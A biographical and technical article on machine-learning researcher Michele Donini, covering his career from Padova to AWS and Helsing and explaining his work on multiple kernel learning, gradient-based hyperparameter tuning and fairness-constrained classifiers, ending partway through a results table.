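# Michele Donini: Machine-Learning Research from Padova to Amazon and Helsing

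## Career record and basic concepts

Michele Donini is an Italian machine-learning researcher. Machine learning is the design of programs that improve at a task by fitting to data. Donini has worked mostly on how to choose the representations and settings that learning depends on, and on how to keep a trained model from treating one group of people worse than another. He took his doctorate at the University of Padova (Padua in English), did research at the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia (IIT) in Genoa, and then joined Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. By October 2024 he was at Helsing, a defence company.

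The fairness work is the main reason to follow his career, because he has done it both as theory and as commercial software. In 2018 he and four co-authors published a training method with mathematical guarantees about the fairness of the resulting model. By 2021 he was a co-author of the paper on Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a cloud tool for detecting bias in models. Nearly everything he has published is joint work. A bibliography of computer-science authors, under *Michele Donini*, has at least 56 papers of his between 2014 and 2025. (The University of Padua's *DONINI, MICHELE* page, a repository listing, also includes a 2021 psychotherapy paper on the caregivers of psoriasis patients, which is probably by a namesake.)

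Most of the public evidence about his employers comes from the affiliations on the title pages of papers. These are good evidence of where an author worked but not of when, since months can pass between writing and publication, and authors sometimes update their affiliations in a later version.

### From Padova to Helsing

Donini took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Padova in 2010 and a master's in 2012, according to the author note in Aiolli and Donini's *EasyMKL* (2015). That paper is about combining very large numbers of kernels, which are functions that score how similar two examples are. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Exploiting the structure of feature spaces in kernel learning* (2016), in the computer-science track of Padova's Doctoral School in Mathematical Sciences. Fabio Aiolli, his co-author on EasyMKL, supervised it. Francesca Rossi, who coordinated the track, later wrote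 a workshop paper with Donini on combining many random neural networks by voting.

Donini's thesis already contains several of his later subjects. He started from the problem of representation. Somebody has to decide how to describe the data before any learning happens, and a good algorithm can fail if the description is bad. Deep neural networks, which learn their own description layer by layer, were by then the leading method. Donini acknowledged this but objected that they were poorly understood in theory, slow to train and liable to settle on solutions that were only locally best. He liked kernel methods because they keep the description of the data separate from the learning algorithm. He thought they scaled badly and usually gave shallow representations, and he set out to fix both problems. The field mostly chose deep networks instead, and Donini partly followed, with publications from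 2020 on that include work on deep graph networks and text generation.

The thesis also has an applied part, in which Donini worked on segmenting MRI scans, on counting stair steps in real time for a game meant to get people to climb stairs, and on multitask learning, in which a program learns several related tasks together so that what is learned on one can improve the others. He returned to multitask learning two years later in his fairness research. *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification* (2018), which he wrote with Oneto, Elders and a fourth author, treated demographic groups as the related tasks.

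By then he was at IIT. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (2018), the paper by Donini, Oneto and colleagues with the fairness guarantees, lists him and Massimiliano Pontil in the institute's unit for computational statistics and machine learning in Genoa. The multitask paper, from October 2018, also places him at IIT. He may well have arrived earlier. In 2017 he began publishing on hyperparameter optimization, the automatic choice of training settings, a subject he and Pontil wrote about together for years. That change of subject only hints at a change of employer, though, and the firm evidence starts in 2018.

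Donini most likely moved to Amazon in 2019. Oneto, Donini and Pontil's *PAC-Bayes and Fairness* (2019), a paper for a conference held on 24–26 April of that year, still lists his affiliation as IIT. So does Donini, Monteiro and colleagues' *Combining heterogeneous data sources for neuroimaging based diagnosis* (2019), published in *NeuroImage* on 15 July, but journals are slow and he may have left Genoa by then. The earliest firm evidence of him at Amazon is a version of Oneto, Donini and colleagues' *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (2019) dated 3 February 2020, which gives him an Amazon email address and the affiliation "Amazon Web Services, Seattle". An AWS research award supported that work.

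Two other papers are consistent with the February date. A May 2020 version of *MARTHE* (2019), a paper by Donini, Franceschi and colleagues on adjusting the learning rate during training, lists Donini's affiliation as Amazon. *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, a 2020 conference paper by Oneto, Donini and Pontil, lists it as AWS.

Amazon describes Donini as "a senior applied scientist" in an editor's note on its research site, which introduces his and Oneto's article *Working toward fairer machine learning*. This is better evidence of his rank at AWS than an affiliation line. The article is undated, but one of the three papers it summarises appeared at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the article is unlikely to be much older than that.

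There is less evidence for Donini's affiliation with Helsing. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, an October 2024 monograph by Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, lists his affiliation only as "Helsing", with no job title or department. Cédric Archambeau, another of the eight authors, has the same affiliation. Three others are listed at AWS, with a note that the work was unrelated to their positions there.

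Donini's departure date from Amazon is hard to narrow down. The last paper in his publication list with "Amazon" in its title is from August 2022, more than two years before the monograph, and a product name in a title is weak evidence of where each author was working. The list's only entry for 2025 is the journal publication of the same monograph. Helsing was his employer as of October 2024, but his role there is unknown, as is whether he has moved since.

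Helsing (2025), in a German-language press release, describes itself as a European defence technology company and mentions its experience with combat drones in Ukraine and with electronic warfare for the Eurofighter jet. It presented an autonomous fighter jet in September 2025 (Helsing, *Latest News*) and AI military software in November 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Helsing Unveils AI Military Software To Challenge Palantir*, 2026). None of this is evidence of Donini's work there or his views on military AI.

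### The basic concepts

A classifier is a function that sorts examples into classes. A lender might use one to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Here $x$ is what the lender knows about an applicant, and $y$ is the true outcome, $+1$ for repayment and $-1$ for default. The classifier computes a number $f(x)$, and the lender approves the loan when $f(x) > 0$.

To find a good $f$, the lender fits it to training data, which are past loans with known $x$ and $y$. Performance on those loans tends to overstate how well $f$ will do on new ones, since a function that had only memorised them would score perfectly. The lender therefore leaves some loans out of the fitting and judges $f$ on these test data.

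A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two examples and equals an inner product in some feature space. In symbols,

$$\kappa(x, x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle,$$

where $\phi$ turns each example into a new list of features, and the angle brackets mean: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Take two applicants, each described by income and savings in some convenient unit, $x = (1, 2)$ and $x' = (3, 1)$. One common kernel takes the inner product of the two descriptions and squares it. The inner product is $1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1 = 5$, so the kernel's value is 25.

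A longer calculation also gives 25. Each applicant can be described by three features: income squared, $\sqrt{2}$ times income times savings, and savings squared. The applicants become $(1, 2\sqrt{2}, 4)$ and $(9, 3\sqrt{2}, 1)$, and their inner product is $9 + 12 + 4 = 25$. The kernel gives this inner product without computing the three features, one of which captures how income and savings interact. This saves almost nothing with two inputs, but with thousands of inputs or an infinite-dimensional feature space, computing the features is impractical or impossible, while the kernel still takes little computation.

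What makes this useful for prediction is that many learning algorithms need only the similarities. A kernel classifier of the kind Donini and colleagues used in 2018 has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, \kappa(x_i, x),$$

where the $x_i$ are the past applicants and training finds the weights $\alpha_i$. The score of a new applicant is a weighted sum of her similarities to the old ones. Swapping in a different kernel changes the description of the data and leaves the rest of the algorithm alone, which is the separation that Donini valued in his thesis.

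A hyperparameter is a setting that controls training but is not learned during it. The standard example is the learning rate, which sets how large a step the program takes each time it adjusts the model. Choosing hyperparameters takes a lot of computation because the lender has to train a model with each value to find out how good that value is. The lender would usually compare the candidates on validation data, a set of loans separate from the training and test data. Tuning on the test data instead would make the test unfair.

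A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups between which a model's behaviour is compared. Here $s$ denotes the sensitive attribute, with two groups $a$ and $b$. Deleting $s$ from the data often fails to prevent discrimination, because other inputs can reveal a person's group. Oneto, Elders and colleagues noted in their multitask paper that deleting the attribute can make a model less accurate without making it fairer. They also pointed out that lenders in some jurisdictions are not allowed to apply different classifiers to different groups. They therefore studied a setting in which the model's builder may use $s$ during training but not when deciding on a new applicant.

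What it means for the model to behave equally across groups is a matter of definition, and two definitions matter most in Donini's papers. Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(f(x) > 0 \mid s = a) = P(f(x) > 0 \mid s = b).$$

Equal opportunity holds when, among people whose true label is positive, every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

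$$P(f(x) > 0 \mid y = 1, s = a) = P(f(x) > 0 \mid y = 1, s = b).$$

The formulas differ only in the condition $y = 1$, but a classifier that never errs can satisfy equal opportunity and still violate demographic parity. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for loans, and 60 in group $a$ and 30 in group $b$ would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those 90 people. Equal opportunity holds because everyone who would repay gets a loan. Demographic parity fails by 30 percentage points because the approval rates are 60% and 30%.

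The lender could close the gap in more than one way:

| Loans approved | Approval rate, $a$ and $b$ | Approval rate among those who would repay, $a$ and $b$ | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would repay | 60% and 30% | 100% and 100% | 0 |
| 30 in each group, all of whom would repay | 30% and 30% | 50% and 100% | 0 |
| 60 in each group, including everyone who would repay | 60% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 30, all in $b$ |

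Cutting group $a$ back to 30 loans gives demographic parity but breaks equal opportunity, because half the people in $a$ who would repay are now refused. Raising group $b$ to 60 loans satisfies both definitions but leads to 30 defaults. Those defaults do not affect equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay. Equal odds, a stricter definition, also requires equal approval rates among people who would not repay. With 60 loans in each group, those rates are 0 out of 40 in group $a$ and 30 out of 70 in group $b$, so equal odds fails.

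The choice of definition for a lender depends a good deal on how much one trusts the labels. Equal opportunity takes repayment as a given fact about each person. If members of group $b$ default more often partly because earlier lenders charged them higher interest, a model can satisfy equal opportunity and still pass that disadvantage on. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores the labels, but it therefore counts a gap in approval rates as unfair even when the gap reflects a real difference in repayment. In practice, a lender can check demographic parity from its own decisions, whereas checking equal opportunity requires knowing who would have repaid, which the lender never observes for the people it turned down.

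Donini and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the field had no consensus on the right definition of fairness, and his own papers use more than one. They built their 2018 method on equal opportunity. A year later, in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, he, Oneto, Andreas Maurer and Pontil used demographic parity.

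## Combining kernels and tuning by gradients

Donini's early research was on multiple kernel learning (MKL), in which a program learns from data how much weight to give each of several kernels in a combined one. The combined kernel is

$$K = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \eta_r K_r, \qquad \eta_r \ge 0,$$

where $K_r$ is a matrix holding the $r$-th kernel's similarity score for every pair of examples, and $\eta_r$ is that kernel's weight.

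When Donini started, MKL had two problems. The more sophisticated methods usually kept every kernel matrix in memory, which made them impractical with a few hundred kernels. They also often failed to beat a plain average of the kernels. Aiolli and Donini thought this second problem came partly from how MKL was usually applied. Experts typically designed a handful of strong kernels, and reweighting kernels that are already good gains little. The alternative was to combine thousands of weak kernels, each built from a small subset of the features and of little use alone. The weights then show which features matter, but learning them requires a method that can handle thousands of kernels.

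### How EasyMKL works

EasyMKL, the algorithm they published in 2015, gives more weight to kernels that put the two classes far apart. The program first adds up all the weak kernels. It then looks for a distribution $\gamma$, which gives each training example a share, such that the shares of the positive examples add up to 1 and so do those of the negative examples. The shares pick out two points in the feature space, a weighted average of the positives and a weighted average of the negatives. The program chooses $\gamma$ to minimise

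$$(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^\top Y \Big(\sum_r K_r\Big) Y \gamma + \lambda \lVert\gamma\rVert^2,$$

where $Y$ is a diagonal matrix of the labels, $+1$ or $-1$. The first term is the squared distance between the two points. The second spreads the shares out, so that the result does not hang on a few odd examples. With $\lambda = 0$ the program finds the closest points of the two classes, and with $\lambda = 1$ every example in a class gets the same share and the points are the centres of the classes.

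With $\gamma$ settled, the program computes how far apart each kernel puts the classes on its own and scales the results into weights:

$$d_r = \gamma^\top Y K_r Y \gamma, \qquad \eta = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert_2}.$$

Suppose there are two kernels, with separations 3 and 4. The 2-norm of $d$ is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the weights are $3/5 = 0.6$ and $4/5 = 0.8$.

Using the plain sum of kernels to find $\gamma$ is a shortcut. Aiolli and Donini began with the harder problem of minimising the 2-norm of $d$. They replaced the 2-norm with the 1-norm, which is the total of the separations and is never smaller. That total equals the separation under the summed kernel, so the optimization doesn't need the individual kernels. As a result, EasyMKL solves a somewhat different problem from the original. The two norms can differ by a factor of up to $\sqrt{R}$, which is 100 for 10,000 kernels. Aiolli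 and Donini argued that the change favours sparser weights, but the support for it is mostly experimental.

The shortcut also means that the program never needs more than two matrices in memory, however many kernels there are. It can compute one kernel matrix, add it to a running total and discard it before computing the next. Once it has $\gamma$, it can go through the kernels again one at a time to get each $d_r$.

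Aiolli and Donini measured memory use on 100 training examples from Splice, a standard dataset. EasyMKL used 47 MB however many kernels they gave it. SPG-GMKL, a rival designed for large numbers of kernels, reached their 2 GB limit at 400 kernels. EasyMKL was no faster, though, taking 0.17 seconds per kernel against SPG-GMKL's 0.15. Its memory use still grows with the square of the number of examples, because a kernel matrix has an entry for every pair of examples.

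### Accuracy against the plain average

For the main accuracy test, Aiolli and Donini generated 10,000 weak kernels for each of six datasets. Each kernel compared examples on a random handful of features, at most five in one version of the test and at most ten in another. They trained on about 10% of each dataset, repeated everything 1,000 times, and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. SimpleMKL, one of three established MKL methods in the comparison, alternates between training a classifier and adjusting the kernel weights. With at most five features per kernel, the mean AUCs were:

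| Dataset | Plain average | SimpleMKL | EasyMKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 63.01% | 77.52% | 79.91% |
| Australian | 92.09% | 91.64% | 92.17% |
| German | 73.04% | 69.71% | 72.71% |
| Splice | 86.56% | 83.48% | 87.87% |
| Batch2 | 95.35% | 94.82% | 98.98% |
| Mushrooms | 98.45% | 97.49% | 97.91% |

EasyMKL did best on four datasets and worse than the average on German and Mushrooms. Its 17-point gain on Diabetes is an outlier, because the average was unusually poor there, barely better than a single kernel picked at random (62.13%). On the other three datasets where EasyMKL won, it beat the average by 0.08 to 3.63 points. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard kernel classifier, scored 80.39% on Diabetes using one ordinary kernel on all eight features, slightly more than EasyMKL. This suggests that 10,000 kernels were unnecessary for Diabetes, although Aiolli and Donini included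 the SVM figure only to indicate how hard the dataset was, and regarded it as not comparable because the feature space differed.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Aiolli and Donini paired EasyMKL with KOMD, a classifier Aiolli had worked on earlier, and paired every other method with an SVM. They said the two classifiers performed similarly in most cases. The difference in classifiers could easily matter for a lead of 0.08 points, but it probably doesn't for Diabetes, where SimpleMKL also beat the average by more than 14 points with an SVM.

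The evidence is better for data with many useless features, which EasyMKL was meant for. Aiolli and Donini added artificial features unrelated to the labels, up to ten times as many as the original ones, and EasyMKL's lead over the average grew as they added more. Even so, they were surprised at how well the average performed.

Lauriola and Aiolli (2020) presented *MKLpy*, a software library that includes EasyMKL, and warned that several MKL algorithms do no better than averaging the kernels and that researchers rarely test against that baseline. They also pointed out that EasyMKL can give a kernel a high weight merely because its values are large. For example, multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies its separation $d_r$ by ten. They recommended putting all kernels on the same scale first.

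EasyMKL combines weak kernels chosen in advance. In his thesis, Donini also studied how to choose them, using a measure of expressiveness he called spectral complexity. Roughly, a more expressive kernel lets a classifier fit more complicated patterns. He used the measure to build families of kernels ordered from simple to complex, then combined each family with EasyMKL. Polynomial kernels are one example, since higher powers of the inner product give features that multiply more inputs together.

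### One kernel per voxel

In their 2019 neuroimaging study, Donini and colleagues took the idea of weak kernels to its limit by giving each feature its own kernel. They wanted to tell patients from healthy people by combining brain scans with clinical data such as age and test answers. For 227 people from an Alzheimer's database, they used 168,130 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) and 25 clinical variables as features. A second dataset, with 30 patients with depression and 30 healthy people, required 713,860 kernels.

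The team also added a step that discards every kernel whose weight falls below a threshold, and called the result EasyMKLFS, for feature selection. This time they fed the kernels from all the MKL methods into the same SVM, which removes the mismatch of classifiers in the 2015 paper. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on healthy people:

| Method | Alzheimer's | Depression |
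|---|---|---|
| SVM, clinical data only | 52.12% | 79.67% |
| SVM, scans only | 84.08% | 67.00% |
| SVM, scans and clinical data joined | 84.10% | 67.00% |
| SimpleMKL, one kernel per scan and per clinical variable | 84.29% | 79.67% |
| EasyMKL, one kernel per feature | 87.97% | 80.02% |
| EasyMKLFS, one kernel per feature | 92.38% | 80.01% |

SimpleMKL ran out of memory when the team tried it with one kernel per feature. EasyMKLFS clearly performed best on the Alzheimer's data, and its predictions differed significantly from those of every other method in the team's tests. Almost all the voxels it kept were in or near the hippocampus and amygdala, which earlier research had linked to the disease, whereas two standard feature-selection methods also picked voxels scattered across the brain.

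The results call for caution because doctors diagnose dementia partly from clinical tests, so a model given those tests can predict the diagnosis from the same evidence used to make it. Donini and colleagues removed the ten clinical variables that correlated most clearly with the diagnosis. But they kept some individual questions from a standard dementia questionnaire, and EasyMKL gave five of these the highest clinical weights, so some circularity may remain.

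The depression result is much weaker. Discarding kernels brought no improvement over plain EasyMKL, and an SVM that used no brain scans came within 0.34 points of EasyMKLFS. With 60 participants, one person accounts for about 1.7 points, so the scans added next to nothing. Donini and colleagues blamed noisy scans and unreliable labels, citing a field trial in which clinicians agreed poorly on who had major depression. They still saw an advantage in EasyMKLFS because it uses fewer features, which makes it easier to interpret.

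EasyMKL has since had some use in neuroscience. *Characterizing social and cognitive EEG-ERP through multiple kernel learning* applied it to electrical recordings of brain activity.

### Reverse and forward hypergradients

EasyMKLFS still left three hyperparameters to choose: the threshold, $\lambda$ and a setting of the SVM. Donini and colleagues chose them by trying values from a list for each. A full grid over their lists has $21 \times 11 \times 4 = 924$ combinations, and each further hyperparameter would multiply that number. If the validation error changes smoothly with the hyperparameters, one can instead compute the direction in which the error falls and move the hyperparameters that way. This requires the hypergradient, the gradient of the validation error with respect to the hyperparameters.

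Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared two ways to compute it. The other two authors were Paolo Frasconi and Massimiliano Pontil. They described training as a sequence of $T$ steps,

$$s_t = \Phi_t(s_{t-1}, \lambda), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T,$$

where the state $s_t$ contains the model's weights and anything else the training algorithm keeps track of, $\Phi_t$ is the update at step $t$, and $\lambda$ now stands for the whole list of hyperparameters. The aim is to minimise $f(\lambda) = E(s_T)$, the validation error at the end of training. Each step depends on the hyperparameters both directly and through the previous state. Two matrices of derivatives capture this:

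$$A_t = \frac{\partial \Phi_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}, \qquad B_t = \frac{\partial \Phi_t}{\partial \lambda}.$$

Forward mode tracks how the current state would change if the hyperparameters changed. With $Z_t = ds_t/d\lambda$, the chain rule gives

$$Z_t = A_t Z_{t-1} + B_t, \qquad \nabla f(\lambda) = \nabla E(s_T)\, Z_T,$$

starting from $Z_0 = 0$. The program can update $Z_t$ alongside training and then forget the earlier states.

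For reverse mode, the authors treated each training step as a constraint with its own row of Lagrange multipliers $\alpha_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = E(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\big(\Phi_t(s_{t-1}, \lambda) - s_t\big).$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to the states to zero gives $\alpha_T = \nabla E(s_T)$ and $\alpha_t = \alpha_{t+1} A_{t+1}$. The hypergradient is then $\sum_t \alpha_t B_t$. The program must finish training and then work backwards from the last step to the first.

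A model with a single weight $w$ shows that both modes give the same answer. Its training loss is $w^2/2$, its validation error is $w^2$, and its only hyperparameter is the learning rate $\lambda = 0.5$. Each step is $w_t = (1 - \lambda) w_{t-1}$, so $A_t = 0.5$ and $B_t = -w_{t-1}$. Starting from $w_0 = 4$, two steps give $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The gradient of the validation error at $w_2$ is 2.

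- In forward mode, $Z_1 = -4$ and $Z_2 = 0.5 \cdot (-4) - 2 = -4$, so the hypergradient is $2 \cdot (-4) = -8$.
- In reverse mode, $\alpha_2 = 2$ and $\alpha_1 = 2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$, so the hypergradient is $2 \cdot (-2) + 1 \cdot (-4) = -8$.

The negative sign means that a slightly higher learning rate would have lowered the validation error.

The two modes differ in how much time and memory they need. Reverse mode takes only a constant factor longer than training, even with thousands of hyperparameters, but it has to store every state from the training run. The largest network in the 2017 paper had a state of more than 30 million numbers. Storing 10,000 steps of that at four bytes per number would take over a terabyte. Forward mode stores only the current state and $Z_t$, which has one column per hyperparameter, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of hyperparameters. It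 therefore suits a large model with a few hyperparameters, while reverse mode suits a smaller model with many.

Forward mode also gives a hypergradient of the current validation error at every step, so a program can adjust the hyperparameters during training. Franceschi and colleagues called this real-time hyperparameter optimization.

### The 2017 experiments

The data-cleaning experiment used reverse mode because it had 5,000 hyperparameters. Franceschi and colleagues took 5,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave half of them wrong labels. Each training image had its own hyperparameter, a weight between 0 and 1, and a cap on the sum of the weights pushed many of them to zero. The program tuned the weights to minimise the error on 5,000 validation images with correct labels, then dropped the training images with zero weight.

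A simple linear classifier trained on all the data, including the wrong labels, reached 87.74% accuracy on the test images. When an oracle removed the mislabelled images, it reached 90.46%. The data-cleaning method reached between 90.00% and 90.09%, depending on the cap, and so achieved at least 83% of the possible improvement. This is a good result, though the authors acknowledged that the set-up was not necessarily realistic, since it needs many labels known to be correct. They also did not compare the method with training on the 5,000 clean validation images alone, which would have shown how much the cleaned data contributed.

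In another reverse-mode experiment, the program learned how closely related the classes in an image-recognition task were, with a separate hyperparameter for each pair of classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, was 71.62%, compared with 67.47% when the classes shared no information. The experiment used only 50 training images because sharing information between classes helps most when data are scarce.

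The phone-classification experiment tested the real-time method on a large network. A phone is a speech sound, and the network had to sort 25-millisecond slices of recorded speech into 183 classes. It also trained on a secondary task meant to help with the main one. The experiment had three hyperparameters: the learning rate, the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and the weight of the secondary task.

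| Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no secondary task | 59.81% | 12 min |
| Random search | 60.36% | 300 min |
| Real-time tuning from known good values | 61.97% | 164 min |
| Real-time tuning from zero | 61.38% | 289 min |

The last row is the most informative because all three hyperparameters started at zero, so the network at first could not learn at all, and the method still found better settings than random search did in about the same time. The 61.97% is harder to interpret because that run started from values that earlier researchers had found, one of them by grid search, and the 164 minutes exclude the work of finding them. According to the paper, its best results were very similar to those of existing speech recognisers that used a secondary task. The experiment therefore shows that the method can match careful manual tuning, but not that it can beat it.

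The method also has its own learning rate for the hyperparameters, and the authors set that rate by hand. They wanted the method tested on more varied data before anyone adopted it as a standard tool.

### Gradient-based tuning among other methods

In the 2024 monograph on hyperparameter optimization, Franceschi and colleagues wrote that gradient-based approaches "have mostly found application in academic contexts". Four of the monograph's eight authors had written the 2017 paper, so this assessment covers their own work.

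This is partly because hypergradients require both the validation measure and the training process to be differentiable. Many important hyperparameters, such as the number of layers in a network, are whole numbers or choices from a list. Researchers can sometimes get around this by tuning the probability of each choice instead, but the monograph describes that as a field still in development. Using hypergradients also requires differentiating through the training algorithm, whereas most other methods only require running it and checking the score.

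Random search is the simplest of these other methods and easy to run on many machines at once. Bayesian optimization uses a statistical model of past trials to choose the next hyperparameters to try. It usually needs far fewer trials than random search, but runs them mostly one after another. Its successes are also more famous. DeepMind used it to tune AlphaGo, raising the program's win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%. Multi-fidelity methods save time by stopping unpromising runs early, and population-based methods train many models in parallel and copy the best ones. Amazon's commercial tuning service is also gradient-free.

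The main strength of hypergradients is still the number of hyperparameters they can handle. Tuning a separate weight for each of 5,000 training images, as in the data-cleaning experiment, would be very hard with Bayesian optimization. The memory problem of reverse mode has also eased. A program can store some of the training states and recompute the rest, which roughly doubles the computation but cuts the number of stored states from $T$ to about $\sqrt{T}$, or from 10,000 to about 100 for a run of 10,000 steps. Implicit differentiation avoids storing the training history by using only the conditions that hold at the end of training, but for that reason it cannot directly tune the learning rate.

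According to the monograph, none of the standard methods can be applied directly to pretraining a large language model, because even the efficient ones need at least a few full training runs. The authors considered research on transferring good hyperparameters from a small model to a large one promising but so far mostly theoretical. They also saw a role for hyperparameter optimization in choosing prompts for a finished model, though gradient methods would again need a workaround because prompts are made of discrete words.

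## Training classifiers under fairness constraints

In 2018 Donini, Oneto, Shai Ben-David, John Shawe-Taylor and Pontil turned equal opportunity into a constraint that can be enforced while training a classifier. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the practice of choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. ERM does not prevent a classifier from making most of its mistakes on one group, especially a small one. Their method, fair empirical risk minimization (FERM), adds a limit on how much the loss on positive examples may differ between groups.

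### The constraint and its guarantees

Let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be the loss on one example and $L(f)$ its expected value. The expected loss on the positive examples of group $g$ is

$$L^{+,g}(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y) \mid y = 1, s = g].$$

A classifier is $\epsilon$-fair if $|L^{+,a}(f) - L^{+,b}(f)| \le \epsilon$. FERM looks for the classifier that solves

$$\min_f \hat L(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat L^{+,a}(f) - \hat L^{+,b}(f)| \le \hat\epsilon,$$

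where the hats on the losses mean averages over the training data.

The meaning of the constraint depends on the loss. The hard loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. In the lending example, $L^{+,a}$ is then the share of applicants the lender refuses among those in group $a$ who would repay. With the hard loss and $\epsilon = 0$, the constraint is exactly equal opportunity. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, approval rates among people who would repay may differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. Imposing the same limit on the negative examples as well gives equal odds.

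A classifier can be fair on the training data and unfair on new people, so the authors proved a bound on how much worse things can get. Suppose that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average loss on $n$ examples is within $B(\delta, n)$ of the expected loss for every classifier under consideration. Let $n_a$ and $n_b$ be the numbers of positive training examples in the two groups, and set $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon + B(\delta, n_a) + B(\delta, n_b)$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 6\delta$, the FERM solution $\hat f$ satisfies both

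$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) \le 2B(\delta, n)$$

and

$$|L^{+,a}(\hat f) - L^{+,b}(\hat f)| \le \epsilon + 2B(\delta, n_a) + 2B(\delta, n_b),$$

where $f^*$ is the best $\epsilon$-fair classifier. With enough data, FERM is therefore nearly as accurate as the best fair classifier and nearly as fair as requested.

For many kernel classifiers, $B$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If a lender has 10,000 past loans, of which only 100 are repaid loans to members of group $b$, then, ignoring constants, $B$ is about 0.01 for the whole dataset but 0.1 for those 100 loans. The fairness guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups, which are often the ones it is meant to protect. The theorem also assumes that new applicants come from the same distribution as the old ones and that the program finds the best solution.

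### Making the constraint convex

Finding that solution is very difficult with the hard loss. A small change to the classifier usually changes no predictions and occasionally flips one, so the loss is flat except for sudden jumps, and its gradient can't be used to improve the classifier. The constraint is also not convex, so a weighted average of two classifiers that satisfy it may violate it.

Donini and colleagues therefore replaced the hard loss in the objective with the hinge loss, the standard convex loss for SVMs, and the hard loss in the constraint with the linear loss $(1 - yf(x))/2$. With the linear loss, the constraint compares average scores instead of approval rates. The new problem is convex, so standard solvers can find its global optimum.

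For a kernel classifier $f(x) = \langle w, \phi(x) \rangle$, let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the average feature vectors of the positive examples in each group, and let $u = u_a - u_b$. The constraint becomes

$$|\langle w, u \rangle| \le \epsilon,$$

with a factor of 2 absorbed into $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon = 0$, the weight vector $w$ must be perpendicular to $u$. This is equivalent to removing the component along $u$ from every example and then training an ordinary SVM.

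For a linear model with $\epsilon = 0$, the method is simpler still. The program picks the feature $i$ whose averages differ most between the groups, drops it, and replaces every other feature $j$ with

$$\tilde x_j = x_j - x_i \frac{u_j}{u_i}.$$

Suppose the positive examples have average features $(3, 2)$ in group $a$ and $(1, 1)$ in group $b$, so $u = (2, 1)$. The first feature has the larger difference, and the only new feature is $x_2 - x_1/2$. Its average is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ in group $a$ and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ in group $b$. Any linear model trained on this feature gives the two groups' positive examples the same average score. (In Donini and colleagues' preprint the ratio is upside down. That version would give $x_2 - 2x_1$, with averages of $-4$ and $-1$.)

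Equal average scores do not ensure equal rates of positive predictions. Say four people in each group would repay, and the lender approves anyone whose new feature is above zero. If the feature is 0.5 for all four people in group $a$, and $-0.5$, $-0.5$, $-0.5$ and 3.5 in group $b$, both averages are 0.5. The lender approves all four people in $a$ but only one in $b$.

The authors bounded this error too. The gap in approval rates is at most the gap under the linear loss plus

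$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{g \in \{a,b\}} \left| \hat{\mathbb{E}}[\operatorname{sign}(f(x)) - f(x) \mid y = 1, s = g] \right|.$$

In the example $\hat\Delta = 0.75$, which is exactly the gap between 100% and 25%. On the five real datasets in the paper it was much smaller, between 0.03 and 0.06. These small values support the approximation, but the inequality applies to a particular sample, so the gap on new data can be larger. On the Drug dataset, $\hat\Delta$ was 0.03, while FERM's gaps on test data ranged from 0.05 to 0.10.

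### Results on five datasets

The experiments used $\epsilon = 0$ on five public datasets:

- Arrhythmia: detecting irregular heartbeats in 452 patients, with sex as the sensitive attribute.
- COMPAS: predicting violent reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute.
- Adult: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, by sex.
- German: predicting credit risk, by whether the person is a foreigner.
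- Drug: predicting whether a person has ever used heroin, by ethnicity.

Donini and colleagues left out several common datasets on which an SVM's gap was already below 10 points. This is reasonable for testing a remedy, but the results provide little evidence of how well it works when the initial gap is small.

An obvious worry is that careful tuning alone might produce a fair classifier. To check this, the authors tuned an ordinary SVM in two steps, first shortlisting the hyperparameters that gave at least 90% of the best accuracy and then picking the ones with the smallest gap. They also compared FERM with a method by Zafar and colleagues, which puts a different fairness constraint into training. The table gives accuracy and the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for linear models without access to the sensitive attribute:

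| Dataset | SVM tuned for accuracy | SVM tuned for fairness | Zafar and colleagues | FERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 75%, gap 11 | 71%, gap 10 | 67%, gap 5 | 75%, gap 5 |
| COMPAS | 73%, gap 13 | 72%, gap 12 | 69%, gap 10 | 73%, gap 7 |
| Adult | 78%, gap 10 | 78%, gap 9 | 76%, gap 5 | 75%, gap 1 |
| German | 71%, gap 16 | 69%, gap 11 | 62%, gap 13 | 69%, gap 6 |
| Drug | 79%, gap 25 | 79%, gap 25 | 66%, gap 6 | 79%, gap 10 |

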